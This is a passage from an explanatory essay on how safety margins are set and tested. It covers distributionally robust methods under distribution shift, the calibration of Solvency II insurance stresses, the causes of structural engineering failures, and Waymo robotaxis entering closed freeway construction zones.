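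The first simulation has two products, each with an average demand of 50 and a standard deviation of 2. Each unsold unit costs 1, and each missed sale costs 3 for the first product and 5 for the second. The seller can stock at most 105 units in total. When the methods were given the size of the shift but not its direction, DRO generally cost less than satisficing across 500 random directions. Satisficing did worse overall than plain training, and its losses grew with the shift.

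Li and colleagues then revealed the direction and made the methods guess the size. The true shift was 16 units, and the guesses ranged from a third of that to four times as much. The results depended on which product became more popular:

- If demand rose mainly for the second product, both methods could beat plain training when the guess was far too small, and satisficing could beat DRO. When the guess was too large, DRO did better than satisficing, but its costs also rose as the guess grew.
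- If demand rose mainly for the first product, DRO stayed close to plain training for small guesses and became worse for large ones. Satisficing deteriorated much faster.

The limit of 105 units explains much of this. The best orders for the original demand already add up to about 103.3 units, so the methods could add less than 2 units of stock. Instead, they moved capacity from the first product to the second, because running out of the second costs more. A larger radius mostly moved more capacity in this direction, on the assumption that the second product would be the one to run short.

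The second simulation lets the seller add stock more freely. Demand at each of ten stores averages 20, with a standard deviation of about 7. The seller can order early at 5, 10 or 20 per unit, place emergency orders at 30, or move stock between stores. Average demand then rises by a Euclidean distance of 4 across the ten stores, or about 1.3 units per store if the rise is even.

When the guess was too small, both robust methods generally cost less than plain training, and satisficing was cheaper than DRO if the guess was far too small. When the guess was too large, the result depended on the price of early orders. At a price of 5, DRO's orders were so large that it cost substantially more than satisficing or plain training. At a price of 20, its orders were more cautious, and it could cost less than satisficing.

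Plain training already includes a margin when early orders are cheap. At a price of 5, a store that could not share stock would order about 27 units, because an emergency order costs six times as much. This is 7 units more than average demand, a margin more than five times the size of the shift. The extra stock from DRO soon cut emergency and transport costs almost to zero, and any stock added after that was wasted.

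The choice of method also depends on whether the seller cares about average costs or costs on bad days. Satisficing had a lower 95th-percentile cost than DRO for most guesses at all three prices.

In the known-direction tests, both methods had information that real developers often lack. The tests show how much harm a wrong guess can do, but not whether a developer could have guessed well from past data.

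### Real differences between places and years

Benchmarks built from real data provide a harder test. An early benchmark for data in tables, *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (2023), collected 15 yes-or-no prediction tasks from fields such as finance, education and health care. Each task has a shift between the training and test data.

Liu and colleagues found 169 pairs of training and test conditions in which accuracy dropped by more than 8 percentage points, and attributed about 80% of these drops mainly to outcome shift. For a smaller set of pairs, they trained 22 methods with 200 settings each. The last column of the table shows how much of the variation in these models' accuracy after the shift can be predicted from their accuracy before it.

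| Task and shift | Drop in accuracy | Share due to outcome shift | Variation predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, younger to older Californians | 11.2 points | 0% | 84% |
| Public health insurance, 2010 to 2017 | 6.4 points | 13% | 75% |
| Taxi trips, New York to Bogotá | 16.1 points | 100% | 51% |
| Public health insurance, Nebraska to Louisiana | 16.5 points | 62% | 38% |
| Income, California to Puerto Rico | 10.3 points | 89% | 19% |
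| Road accidents, California to Oregon | 21.6 points | 60% | 4% |

The first row is a covariate shift that Liu and colleagues constructed by changing the mix of ages. Models that did well before the change generally did well after it. In the accident data, accuracy in California was almost no help in predicting accuracy in Oregon. A developer who chose a radius by cross-validation on Californian data would have had little reason to expect it to suit Oregon.

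The only change over time in the table was mostly a covariate shift. The evidence that outcome shift dominates therefore comes largely from models moved between places. Past data may be a better guide for a system that stays in one place, although one pair of years is weak evidence.

A 2025 revision expanded the study to 8 datasets, 172 pairs and 45 methods, with 90,000 combinations of methods and settings. Robust methods did no better than ordinary ones. The type of model and the procedure for choosing its settings affected performance more than the ambiguity set or its radius. For these tasks, a developer would gain more by trying a different type of model than by refining the radius.

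These results concern errors that are common even before a shift. A model with 80% accuracy makes 200 mistakes in every 1,000 predictions, while the vehicle's margin is meant to allow only 5 failures in 1,000 stops. A method that barely improves average accuracy could still prevent rare, serious failures, which the benchmarks do not measure.

Liu and colleagues also found that a small amount of data from the new conditions helped a lot. In the income task, they tested the effect of adding 250 records from Puerto Rico to 20,000 training records from California. Where a developer can collect such a sample before full deployment, it may be more useful than any estimate of the shift based on old data.

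### Badly shaped ambiguity sets

Defenders of DRO can reply that the benchmarks tested the wrong ambiguity sets. If a set contains mostly shifts that never happen and leaves out those that do, DRO won't work well at any radius. The newsvendor problem supports this reply, since DRO began to change the order quantity once Li and colleagues restricted the set to shifts in average demand.

Hongseok Namkoong, who co-authored the study with Liu, agrees that shape is a large part of the problem. In a talk from about 2024, *Toward a inductive modeling language for distribution shifts*, he calls the usual choice of set arbitrary and driven mainly by mathematical convenience. In an analysis of 10,000 DRO models, the effect of the set varied from one prediction task to another. The worst-case distributions for a model trained on California did not resemble any of the real states it might be used in.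 When the researchers trained tree-based models on one such distribution, accuracy improved in the worst of 50 states but fell a lot overall.

Namkoong's attempts to improve the shape had mixed results. The researchers let only the variables that differed most between groups shift, and performance varied greatly with which variables they chose. For the move from Nebraska to Louisiana, the largest change was in how insurance coverage depended on income, which a developer with data only from Nebraska would not have known.

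Work from 2026 reports better results with other shapes. Chen, Berrett and colleagues (2026), in *Bulk-Calibrated Credal Ambiguity Sets*, allow a fraction ε of future cases to come from anywhere within a region that holds most of the data. The worst-case average cost within the region is then:

(1 − ε) × average cost under the central distribution + ε × highest cost in the region

This set can change the newsvendor's order. For the seven days of demand in the earlier example, the best order rises from 120 copies to 132 if 10% of future days can have any demand between 60 and 150. If only 5% of days can, the best order stays at 120.

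Chen and colleagues report that their method did better than standard DRO methods on simulated stock orders with heavy-tailed demand, on house prices in different parts of California, and on classifying online comments about different demographic groups. But the developer still has to choose ε without data from the new conditions, so the method doesn't settle how large a margin to use. It also needs at least 738 observations to show with 95% confidence that the region holds 95% of cases, and about 74,000 to show that it holds 99.5%.

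The set of shifts to protect against can also be defined without a radius. *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (Kim, Jo and Chae, 2026) starts with TabPFN, a model trained in advance to make predictions from new tables of data. In a simulation where two large groups supplied 90% of the training data but only half of the test data, TabPFN's accuracy averaged about 66% across the groups but was only 31% in the worst one. One version of the paper's method sorts the training data into estimated groups and protects against every possible mixture of them. It raised average accuracy in the worst group on five benchmarks and on a US census income task, while average accuracy across groups remained competitive.

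The method assumes that the same groups will be present after the shift, but in different proportions. Changed proportions can explain some apparent outcome shifts. For example, if people who speak little English are present in the Californian data but more common in Puerto Rico, and the model has no language variable, outcomes will differ between the two places for people with similar records. But the method can find such a group only if the recorded variables reveal it, and it offers no protection against a group that was absent from the training data.

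The shape of the sets therefore explains some of the poor benchmark results, which weakens the case against DRO as a whole. This gives less support to the idea of learning the margin from past data, because choosing a better shape requires knowing what kind of change to expect, and the successful tests used changes of roughly the kind that the sets were built for.

### A test that could decide

Researchers could settle much of this by collecting many real shifts and replaying them in order. For each shift, they would set every method's ambiguity set and radius using only data from before the shift, then measure coverage and regret afterwards, separately for covariate and outcome shifts. They would use the same type of model for every method and also run each one at radius zero, so that differences in the model or the central distribution are not mistaken for effects of the radius. The comparison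 should also include a method that has no margin but gets a small sample from the new conditions.

If the radii covered later changes about as often as intended and lowered regret, the expected-shift view would have the evidence it now lacks. If they worked only for kinds of change already in the record, developers would need another basis for the rest of the margin.

The test would need about 150 independent changes to distinguish 95% coverage from 90%, with a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting the shortfall. Liu and colleagues' 169 pairs come from only five datasets, so they are far from independent. Distinguishing 99.5% from 99% would take about 1,600 independent changes, which makes the test much less practical for the rare failures that safety margins are often meant to prevent.

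## Did insurance capital requirements cover the losses that came?

Soon after EU regulators calibrated their insurance stresses to the 99.5% standard, European interest rates fell below any level in the euro data they had used. Insurance therefore offers a rare chance to check a published tail probability against what happened next.

Falling interest rates can ruin a life insurer because it promises payments decades ahead. A payment of €100 million due in 20 years costs €67 million to fund today if money earns 2% a year, but €82 million if it earns 1%. The insurer's bonds also gain value when rates fall, but if they mature before the payments are due, their value rises by less than the cost of funding the payments, and the insurer loses capital.

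### A stress that shrank with the rates

The original standard formula cut each interest rate by a fixed percentage, such as 31% for ten-year rates, and left negative rates unchanged. Regulators kept a minimum rise of one percentage point but left out the similar minimum fall that CEIOPS had suggested.

The European Insurance and Occupational Pensions Authority (EIOPA), which replaced CEIOPS in 2011, tested the formula in 2016, the formula's first year in use. For each day from 1999 to mid-2015, EIOPA's *Discussion Paper on SII DR SCR Review* compared the stress with the change in the ten-year euro swap rate, a standard market interest rate, over the next 12 months. The rate fell by more than the stress for long periods in 2011 and in 2014 to 2015. British rates gave similar results. Preventing the breaches would have required a minimum stress of about 1.5 points, so a one-point minimum would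 not have been enough.

In its advice to the European Commission, EIOPA (2018) listed the largest one-year falls in euro rates. The last two columns of the table show the results of applying the original formula and its eventual replacement to the rate at the start of each fall.

| Maturity | Starting rate | Largest fall | Original stress | Revised stress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 5.1% | 4.1 points | 3.8 points | 4.1 points |
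| 5 years | 4.9% | 2.4 points | 2.3 points | 2.7 points |
| 10 years | 3.3% | 1.9 points | 1.0 points | 1.9 points |
| 20 years | 3.7% | 2.2 points | 1.1 points | 2.4 points |

The original stress was nearly right for short maturities but about half the size needed for long ones, which matter most to life insurers. The falls in 10-year and 20-year rates ended in June 2012, more than two years before the Commission adopted the formula, so the stress had already proved too small before any insurer had to apply it.

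The downward stress was flawed because it measured changes in interest rates as percentages, which mean little when rates are close to zero. A rise from 0.05% to 0.25% is tiny for an insurer, but it counts as a rise of 400%. More data would not have corrected this, since the downward stress hardly changed when EIOPA recalculated the percentages with figures up to 2016.

The treatment of negative rates was a plainer mistake. By 2016, some German government bonds had paid negative rates for more than a year, and the rates were still falling. An insurer exposed to those rates did not have to hold capital against a further fall. EIOPA's chairman told the Commission that the approach "does not cater for negative interest rates" (Bernardino (2018), in *EIOPA's second set of advice to the European Commission on specific items*).

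EIOPA wrote in its advice that the formula led to "a severe under-estimation of the risks" and did not meet Article 101(3) of the Solvency II Directive, which sets the 99.5% standard. By EIOPA's own account, insurers could follow the detailed rules exactly and still fall short of the standard those rules were meant to implement.

### The revised stress

EIOPA's replacement combines a percentage cut with a fixed one. For ten-year rates:

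stressed rate = 0.60 × current rate − 0.61 percentage points

EIOPA found these numbers by adding about 1.5 points to every past ten-year rate, which made them all positive, and then calculating the percentage changes. Subtracting the 1.5 points at the end produces the fixed part of the cut, which keeps the stress from disappearing as rates approach zero.

| Ten-year rate | Fall under the original formula | Fall under the revised formula |
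|---|---|---|
| 4% | 1.24 points | 2.21 points |
| 2% | 0.62 points | 1.41 points |
| 0.5% | 0.16 points | 0.81 points |
| −0.5% | 0 | 0.41 points |
| −1.17% | 0 | 0 |

The last row is zero because *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2026/269* (2026) adds a floor for stressed rates. The floor is −1.25% for maturities of one to seven years and rises to −0.893% at 20 years. The European Commission did not want insurers to hold capital against rates far below any that major currencies had experienced. But the lowest rate in EIOPA's 2018 data, for two-year Swiss francs, was −1.22%. If that rate returned, an insurer would have to prepare for a further fall of only 0.03 percentage points. The new formula's lower limit is therefore close to the historical record, whereas the original formula's was zero. One alternative EIOPA considered in 2018 had a lower floor for short maturities, starting at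 −2%, so that some stress would remain even at the record low.

EIOPA reported that its formula passed a test against past rates. An early version failed, with 210 daily breaches for the ten-year euro rate when the 0.5% target allowed about 21. Changing one step in the calculation cut the number to 22. However, the formula could hardly fail, because the test used the same data that had set the stress, and a percentile calculated from a set of yearly changes always leaves about the intended share of those changes beyond it.

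During 2022, the ten-year euro swap rate rose from about 0.3% to just over 3%. From that starting point, the original formula assumed a rise of 1 percentage point, and the revised one assumes about 1.1. The regulation adopted in 2025 keeps the upward stresses that EIOPA proposed in 2018 for maturities up to 20 years. Before regulators adopted the revised upward stress, rates had therefore already risen by more than it assumes, just as they had fallen by more than the original downward stress assumed.

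### Ten years from warning to revision

The regulation applies from 30 January 2027, just over ten years after EIOPA first published its test. Insurers and their supervisors disagreed more about when to fix the fault than about the fault itself. Insurance Europe argued in its *Comments Template on Consultation Paper on EIOPA's second set of advice* (2018) that EIOPA should leave the subject to a wider review planned for 2020. Other respondents pointed out that a stress that shrinks with rates requires less capital when rates are low, which reduces the pressure on insurers to sell assets at a bad time.

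The cost of the correction was another reason for delay. EIOPA estimated that it would lower the average solvency ratio of life insurers exposed to low rates from 216% to 202%. When EIOPA repeated its recommendation in December 2020, it expected the change to raise capital requirements by 12% on average, according to Scott, Thomson and Ford's *EIOPA publishes recommendations following its 2020 review of Solvency II*. The new stresses will also be phased in over five years (*Solvency II Delegated Regulation Consultation*, 2025), so insurers may not hold the full amount until about 2032.

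The European Actuary's *Solvency II 2020 Review* (2025) presents the new stress as a welcome fix for a shortcoming. But the regulation that introduces it also weakens related requirements, partly because the European Commission considers some existing calibrations "overly conservative". It halves the correlation between falling interest rates and losses on risky bonds from 0.5 to 0.25. For an insurer that would lose €60 million from each, this lowers the combined requirement from €104 million to €95 million. The Commission's reason is that the largest falls in rates did not coincide with the largest losses on risky bonds. This evidence is relevant, but the record behind it includes only a few crises.

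The regulation also changes the stress for promises due in more than 20 years, for which few bonds provide a market rate. Insurers estimate these rates by extending the curve towards an assumed long-run rate. The old formula cut the estimated rates directly, with a cut of 20% at 90 years, for example. Under the new formula, insurers stress the shorter rates, then redraw the curve from them and move the long-run rate by only 0.15 percentage points. Many insurers had asked for this method because it matches how they value their promises. EIOPA rejected it in 2018, partly because it could understate the risk.

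### Testing the equity stress

Since Solvency II began in 2016, world share prices have not come close to falling 39% in a year, so researchers have tested the equity stress by examining how CEIOPS calculated it and comparing it with other estimates.

Mittnik's *Solvency II Calibrations* (2016) calls the equity calibration "seriously flawed" and its parameter values spurious and highly erratic. The criticism covers both the sizes of the stresses and the correlations, for which overlapping yearly returns are especially misleading. With 36 independent years, two unrelated investments would show a correlation above 0.33 or below −0.33 about one time in 20. Tail correlations are even less certain because they depend on the worst few of those years. This may be why CEIOPS found a tail correlation of −0.53 between shares in developed and emerging markets, which would mean one market tended to do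 well when the other crashed.

Option prices can help estimate the risk of a crash when past data are scarce. An option to sell shares at a fixed price pays out if the market falls below that price, so the option's cost shows how much investors will pay for protection against a crash. Bauer and Huggenberger (2022), in *Option-Implied Solvency Capital Requirements*, used options with about a year to run. They first found the distribution of share prices that would explain the option prices. Investors pay more for crash insurance than the average loss it covers, so this distribution exaggerates the chance of a crash. They corrected for this and took the 99.5% loss from the result, repeating the calculation every month from 2006 to 2019.

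| 99.5% loss over one year | Option-based estimate |
|---|---|
| Euro area shares, average | 47.8% |
| Euro area shares, lowest month | 38.4% |
| Euro area shares, highest month | 62.3% |
| US shares, average | 45.5% |
| UK shares, average | 43.0% |

The basic stress of 39% is below all three averages and close to the estimate for the calmest month. The estimates depend on the correction for crash insurance, which no one can observe directly, but Bauer and Huggenberger found that other reasonable assumptions changed the estimates little. The estimates are also near the 45% that CEIOPS recommended from past returns. Two different methods therefore suggest that the stress regulators adopted is too small for its stated probability.

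The swing from 38% to 62% makes the adjustment for market conditions look worse. The highest estimates came during the financial crisis, when share prices were far below their three-year average. In such a market, the Solvency II adjustment lowers the stress to 29%, less than half the option-based figure. That may prevent forced sales, but the standard formula therefore cannot provide 99.5% protection in every year. The 99.5% is at best an average over good and bad markets. The new regulation allows the stress to move even further.

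Bauer and Huggenberger estimated that the fall in the ten-year interest rate at the 99.5% level averaged 1.39 percentage points, almost twice the original stress. The revised stress would have averaged 1.50 points over the same period. Their estimate supports the revision and does not depend on past falls in rates alone.

### How insurers used their discretion

An insurer's reported solvency depends on its own choices as well as on the stresses. Four optional measures let insurers value their promises with a different discount rate or phase in the Solvency II valuation. Suppose an insurer has assets of €75 million, must pay €100 million in 20 years, and needs €5 million of capital. At a discount rate of 2%, the future payment is valued at €67.3 million today, which leaves capital of €7.7 million and a solvency ratio of 154%. If one measure adds 0.2 points to the rate and the capital requirement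 stays the same, the ratio rises to 206%, although the insurer has the same assets and owes the same amount.

Grochola and Schlütter (2023), in *Discretionary Decisions in Capital Requirements under Solvency II*, studied 49 listed insurers from 2016 to 2020. They estimated each insurer's risks from how its share price responded to interest rates, the cost of insuring government debt, and the stock market. They compared these estimates with the measures each insurer reported using.

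The measures raised reported ratios by 29 percentage points on average. The matching adjustment had the largest effect, adding 59 points for the insurers that used it. The volatility adjustment, the most common measure, raised ratios more for insurers that were otherwise less solvent and for those more exposed to interest rates. Grochola and Schlütter conclude that insurers use the measures strategically to raise their ratios and hide their market risks.

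Weak solvency and use of these measures would be linked even if no insurer meant to hide anything. Regulators designed the measures for insurers with long-term guarantees, and those insurers have low ratios without the measures because their guarantees are so sensitive to interest rates. Insurers must also publish the effect of each measure, which is how Grochola and Schlütter obtained their data. But a customer or journalist who compares only the headline ratios will rank some insurers wrongly, and that undermines the case for 99.5% as a common yardstick.

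Insurers were more likely to use internal models if they were larger, more solvent, or less exposed to the risk in question. This suggests that the riskiest insurers often stay with the standard formula, including its faulty interest rate stress. The pattern does not fit the suspicion that weak insurers build internal models to lower their capital requirements.

Even honest modellers can disagree about what the 99.5% standard requires. When UK insurers began to submit their models for approval, they and their regulator still differed on what counts as a one-in-200-year event, as actuaries at the consultancy Hymans Robertson describe in *Imap exposes differences on one-in-200-year risks*. Munroe, Zehnwirth and Goldenberg (2018), in *Solvency capital requirement and the claims development result*, compare four ways to calculate the requirement for claims that take many years to settle:

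1. Hold enough for a 1-in-200 loss on next year's payments.
2. Add the rise in expected later payments that such a bad year would reveal.
3. Add the rise in the risk margin on those later payments as well.
4. Hold enough for a 1-in-200 rise in the estimate of all future payments, as in one version of the standard formula.

They argue that the first two methods provide too little capital, the third is right and the fourth is too cautious. In their example, an insurer expects to pay €7.1 million over ten years. The fourth method requires about €580,000. If next year's payments are roughly normally distributed, the first requires about €190,000, so the same stated probability can produce margins that differ by a factor of three. Their ranking assumes that new claims fit the existing model. If a bad year shows that the model was wrong, they say, the insurer needs information from outside the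 model.

### Failures under earlier and foreign rules

Three well-known cases show what has broken insurers' margins in practice, although none of them happened under Solvency II.

Equitable Life, a British mutual insurer, closed to new customers in December 2000. It operated under the older European rules, which set capital mainly as a fixed percentage of an insurer's reserves. Until 1988 it had sold pensions that guaranteed a minimum yearly income for each pound saved. The guarantee cost little while interest rates were high, and the managers believed they could offset any later cost by paying smaller bonuses to customers who used it. Rates then fell and people lived longer, which made the guarantee valuable. In July 2000, Britain's highest court ruled the smaller bonuses unlawful, which cost Equitable about £1.5 billion. Lord Penrose's official inquiry, which reported in 2004, put most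 of the blame on Equitable. For years it had credited customers with more than its assets were worth, so it had little spare capital when the ruling came.

The US government rescued the insurance group AIG in September 2008. State regulators set capital rules for AIG's insurance companies, but the losses that brought the group down came largely from a subsidiary that sold credit default swaps, contracts that pay out if a debt is not repaid. US law did not treat these as insurance, so the subsidiary did not have to hold reserves against them. According to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's 2011 report, a model had predicted with 99.85% confidence that the safest layers of the debt would never suffer real losses, even in a recession as bad as any since the Second World War. But the contracts required AIG to hand over cash as soon as the market value of the debt fell. The model did not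 cover those payments, and AIG ran out of cash before anyone knew how large the final losses would be.

Hurricane Andrew, which struck Florida in August 1992, bankrupted about ten insurers. At the time, American states mostly required insurers to hold a fixed minimum amount of capital, regardless of the risks they took. Many insurers had judged hurricane risk from their claims in recent decades, when few severe storms had hit the state. Many more people had moved to the coast during that time, so a storm of the same strength would destroy many more insured homes than before.

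A higher percentile would have helped the Florida insurers if they had applied it to a realistic model of storms and houses. It would have helped AIG less, because AIG's model already used a higher confidence level than Solvency II requires but measured the wrong loss. At Equitable Life, extra capital would have lessened the damage, but a 99.5% calculation would have included the court ruling only if someone had thought of it.

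European supervisors have also compiled a database of 180 insurers that failed or came close to failing between 1999 and 2016. The reported causes include poor management, underpriced policies and reserves that were too low. Nearly all these cases arose under the older rules, so they provide little evidence about whether capital set at the 99.5% level covers losses with that probability.

### Few failures since 2016

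Few European insurers have failed since Solvency II began, despite negative interest rates, a pandemic and a sudden rise in rates. *Review of Solvency II*, by a group of actuaries, calls it "a huge improvement" over the previous rules but says it has not achieved all its goals. Early intervention by supervisors may also have prevented some failures.

Spare capital partly explains the absence of failures. The life insurers in EIOPA's 2018 estimate held more than twice their requirement on average, so most would have stayed comfortably above the requirement even after the interest rate stress was corrected. Their customers were safer than the faulty stress alone would suggest. But the spare capital also means that the absence of failures can't be used to test the 99.5% figure. If losses are normally distributed, an insurer with twice the required capital has about a 1 in 8 million chance of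 losing all of it in a year. Under a Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, the chance is about 1 in 1,500. A few years without failures are likely under either distribution.

Insurers were also lucky that rates rose in 2022 rather than fell. The rise was far larger than the stress, but it reduced the value of most life insurers' promises by more than it reduced the value of their bonds. A fall of the same size would have done much more damage. Even so, the rise left Eurovita, an Italian life insurer, short of capital. In early 2023, the authorities took control of it and froze withdrawals, and five larger insurers later helped to rescue its customers.

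Supervisors learn more by comparing each stress with actual market movements than by counting insolvencies, since a market can move further than the stress assumed without bankrupting any insurer. Even then, a shock that hits every insurer at once provides only one observation a year. The table shows the probability that ten independent years would pass without a loss larger than the stress.

| True chance of exceeding the stress in a year | Chance of ten years without a breach |
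|---|---|
| 0.5% | 95% |
| 1% | 90% |
| 2% | 82% |
| 5% | 60% |

Even if losses were ten times as likely to exceed a stress level as intended, the level would more likely than not still appear sound after a decade.

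## Do failures come from thin margins or from errors outside the calculation?

AIG's model measured the wrong loss, and a higher confidence level would not have corrected that error. If most failures begin outside the calculation like this, a larger margin prevents fewer of them than its formula predicts. Fauriat claims that omissions cause most consequential failures, but supports this with well-known examples, not the kind of count that structural engineers have attempted.

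### Surveys of structural failures

Miroslav Matousek and Jörg Schneider, of ETH Zurich, published the best-known survey in 1976. They studied about 800 cases of structural damage and attributed about three-quarters of them, and about 90% of the cost, to human error. The other cases came from risks that designers had knowingly accepted, such as an exceptionally high load. Carelessness and lack of knowledge were by far the most common errors. Only about 4% of errors involved a danger that no one could have known about.

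In 1981, Alastair Walker sorted 120 failures by their main cause:

| Main cause | Share of failures |
|---|---|
| Poor understanding of loads or of how the structure behaves | 43% |
| Faulty erection procedure | 13% |
| Random variation in loads, materials or workmanship | 10% |
| Breach of contract requirements or instructions | 9% |
| Mistakes in drawings or calculations | 7% |
| Misuse, sabotage, deterioration or catastrophe | 7% |
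| Missing information in contract documents | 4% |
| Other | 7% |

The reliability calculations behind structural codes deal mainly with random variation, which caused 10% of these failures. If engineers added enough strength to make such failures ten times rarer, and the extra strength had no effect on the rest, 91 of every 100 failures would still happen. Preventing half of the other 90 instead would leave 55.

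Random variation causes few failures partly because margins are already large, so these figures do not justify thinner ones. If 10 of every 100 failures came from random variation, and a cut in strength made those ten times as common, the total would rise from 100 to 190.

The share of failures attributed to human error also depends on how investigators classify them. Ren, Terwel and van Gelder (2023), in *Human and organizational factors influencing structural safety*, report that many studies put it between 60% and 90%. They are not surprised that the figures are so high, because most investigations stop once they have found someone's mistake. Investigators who looked further might find that the project had too little money for design checks. *Analysis of Subjective Assessments of Structural Failures* also found human error to be the dominant cause in 23 major accidents, but it relied on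 subjective ratings.

Kumalasari Wardhana and Fabian Hadipriono (2003) instead classified 503 US bridge failures mainly by the event that triggered them. Floods and scour, the washing away of soil around foundations, caused 53%. Overloading and collisions caused another 20%. If a flood undermines a shallow foundation, one investigator may blame the flood and another may blame the engineer who chose its depth.

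### Observed and calculated failure rates

If errors outside the calculation cause most failures, structures should fail more often than their calculated failure rates. Wesley Cook and colleagues estimated in 2015 that about one US bridge in 4,700 collapses each year. Over the 75-year design life of an American highway bridge, this adds up to 1.6%. The nominal failure rate for a member of a new bridge is 2 in 10,000, about 80 times lower.

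Many of the bridges that collapsed were older than the current code, and the nominal rate leaves out floods and scour, so the gap does not mean that the code's margins are 80 times too thin. But even if random variation caused only a tenth of the collapses, as in Walker's sample, the collapse rate from that cause alone would be about eight times the nominal rate.

Melchers (1995), in *Human Errors and Structural Reliability*, notes that failures of structures in use very rarely kill anyone. Defenders of existing margins can therefore argue that the whole system of codes, checks and inspections works well, even if the calculated probabilities are wrong.

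### Four failures

The Quebec Bridge collapsed during construction on 29 August 1907 and killed 75 workers. Its designers had lengthened the main span from 1,600 to 1,800 feet without recalculating the weight, and the steel was about 18% heavier than they had assumed. Theodore Cooper, the consulting engineer, learned of this when much of the work was complete and judged the extra stress tolerable. He had already thinned the margin by allowing higher stresses than engineers normally did.

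A Royal Commission reported in 1908 that the weight error alone was serious enough to condemn the bridge, but the collapse began in the latticing that held together the parts of a huge compression member. The Commission found that engineers did not yet know enough about such members to design them economically at that size.

A larger safety factor would probably have saved the bridge if the designers had applied it to the latticing as well as to the main plates. The replacement was about two and a half times as heavy and still stands, but its extra strength could not prevent an accident during construction. In 1916 a casting in the lifting equipment broke while workers were raising the central span, and the span fell into the river, killing 13 people.

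The Tacoma Narrows Bridge in Washington State opened in July 1940 and collapsed four months later in a wind of about 42 miles an hour. Its designers had allowed for a steady wind of at least 100 miles an hour. Wind pressure grows with the square of wind speed, so the bridge could withstand more than five times the steady pressure it faced that day. But the designers' calculation left out how the flexible deck, as it twisted, would change the wind's forces on it in a way that made it twist further.

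In their 1941 report to the US government, Othmar Ammann, Theodore von Kármán and Glenn Woodruff found that the Tacoma Narrows Bridge could safely resist all the static forces that designers normally considered. A larger safety factor on wind pressure would have added sideways strength, but the bridge needed more stiffness against twisting. Its replacement has open trusses 33 feet deep instead of solid girders 8 feet deep. Engineers also began to test models of long bridges in wind tunnels.

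The Northridge earthquake of January 1994 cracked welded joints in more than 100 steel-framed buildings around Los Angeles, although none of them collapsed. US codes allowed designers to divide the earthquake force on such frames by as much as 12, on the assumption that the beams would bend and absorb energy without breaking. The margin therefore depended on that bending. Researchers in a federally funded programme found that many joints broke before the beams had bent far. They blamed brittle weld metal, notches beside the welds and steel that was stronger than specified.

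Stronger steel was a problem because a stronger beam puts more force on its welds before it starts to bend. A larger safety factor on the beams could have made the fractures more likely, but tougher joints would have prevented many of them. Code writers withdrew approval for the standard joint in 1994. Guidelines published in 2000 called for tougher welds, tests of full-size joints, and designs that make the beam bend away from the weld.

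In August 2005, the storm surge from Hurricane Katrina broke floodwalls on two New Orleans drainage canals before the water reached the tops of the walls. The US Army Corps of Engineers had required a safety factor of 1.3 against sliding of the soil. As the water rose, the walls leaned and a gap opened between them and the soil on the canal side. Water filled the gap and pushed against the lower part of the wall, with less soil left to resist it. The designers had not accounted for this gap, although the Corps had seen one form in a field test in the 1980s. The designers had also overestimated the strength of the soil in places.

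Suppose the gap reduces a wall's resistance by 30%. A wall designed with a safety factor of 1.3 then has a factor of 0.91 and fails, while one designed with 1.5 has a factor of 1.05 and just holds. If the soil is also 10% weaker than the designers thought, the second wall fails too. A review panel from the American Society of Civil Engineers criticised 1.3 as too low for walls that protected a city. The Corps later raised the factor, added the gap to its calculations and built gates to keep storm surges out of the canals.

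A larger factor might therefore have helped at Quebec and New Orleans, where the omissions increased a load or reduced a strength that the engineers had calculated. The structures at Tacoma Narrows and Northridge needed a different property from the one the factor increased. Extra strength might therefore have helped in some failures that a survey attributes to "human error", though four famous cases are not enough to establish how common each situation is.

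### Success and shrinking margins

Paul Sibly and Alastair Walker argued in 1977 that major bridge failures follow a pattern. Engineers design the first bridges of a new type cautiously. As these bridges survive, later designers make them longer, lighter or more slender. Eventually an effect that was too small to matter in the early bridges becomes large enough to destroy one. Henry Petroski, an engineer and historian, developed the argument in several books and added that younger engineers often forget why the early designs were so cautious.

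American suspension bridges provide some of the best evidence:

| Bridge | Opened | Main span | Depth of deck structure | Span divided by depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Williamsburg | 1903 | 1,600 feet | 40 feet | 40 |
| Golden Gate | 1937 | 4,200 feet | 25 feet | 168 |
| Bronx–Whitestone | 1939 | 2,300 feet | 11 feet | 209 |
| Tacoma Narrows | 1940 | 2,800 feet | 8 feet | 350 |

Each time a bridge survived, it seemed that the next deck could be more slender, but no earlier bridge had a deck as slender as the one at Tacoma. But slenderness alone does not explain the collapse. The George Washington Bridge opened in 1931 with a 3,500-foot span and no stiffening truss, and its great weight kept it steady.

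The evidence for a regular cycle is much weaker. Sibly and Walker pointed to failures about 30 years apart: the Dee Bridge in 1847, the Tay Bridge in 1879, Quebec in 1907 and Tacoma Narrows in 1940. Several steel box-girder bridges then failed around 1970. Petroski expected another failure around 2000. London's Millennium Bridge closed in June 2000, two days after it opened, because it swayed under pedestrians. But that bridge did not collapse, and the official inquiry into the Tay Bridge blamed poor construction and maintenance as well as poor design.

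Anyone who looks for a cycle can also choose from many failures. If notable bridge failures happen at random, once every five years on average, there is a 70% chance that at least one falls within three years of any predicted date. The list also leaves out disasters that do not fit, such as the Silver Bridge in West Virginia, which collapsed in 1967 after nearly 40 years in use and killed 46 people.

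The mechanism can be real even if failures do not follow a 30-year cycle. It gives developers a reason to distrust a good record when they move a system into conditions the record does not cover. To measure how much this matters, researchers would have to compare the failure rate of designs near the limits of experience with that of designs well within them, including the designs near the limits that survived.

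### Waymo's cars on the freeway

From early April 2026, driverless taxis run by Alphabet's Waymo drove past ramp closure signs and into freeway construction zones more than a dozen times in California and Arizona. A larger stopping margin could not solve this problem. Waymo first restricted freeway driving and then updated its software (Claims Journal, *Waymo Recalling 3,900 Robotaxis Over Risk of Entering Closed Construction Zones*, 2026). It recalled nearly 3,900 cars in June.

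The problem returned in November, when three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. Another appeared to try to get around a traffic break, in which police hold back freeway traffic. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* reports that California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company's driverless cars from the state's freeways starting 11 November, until the company shows it has fixed the problem.

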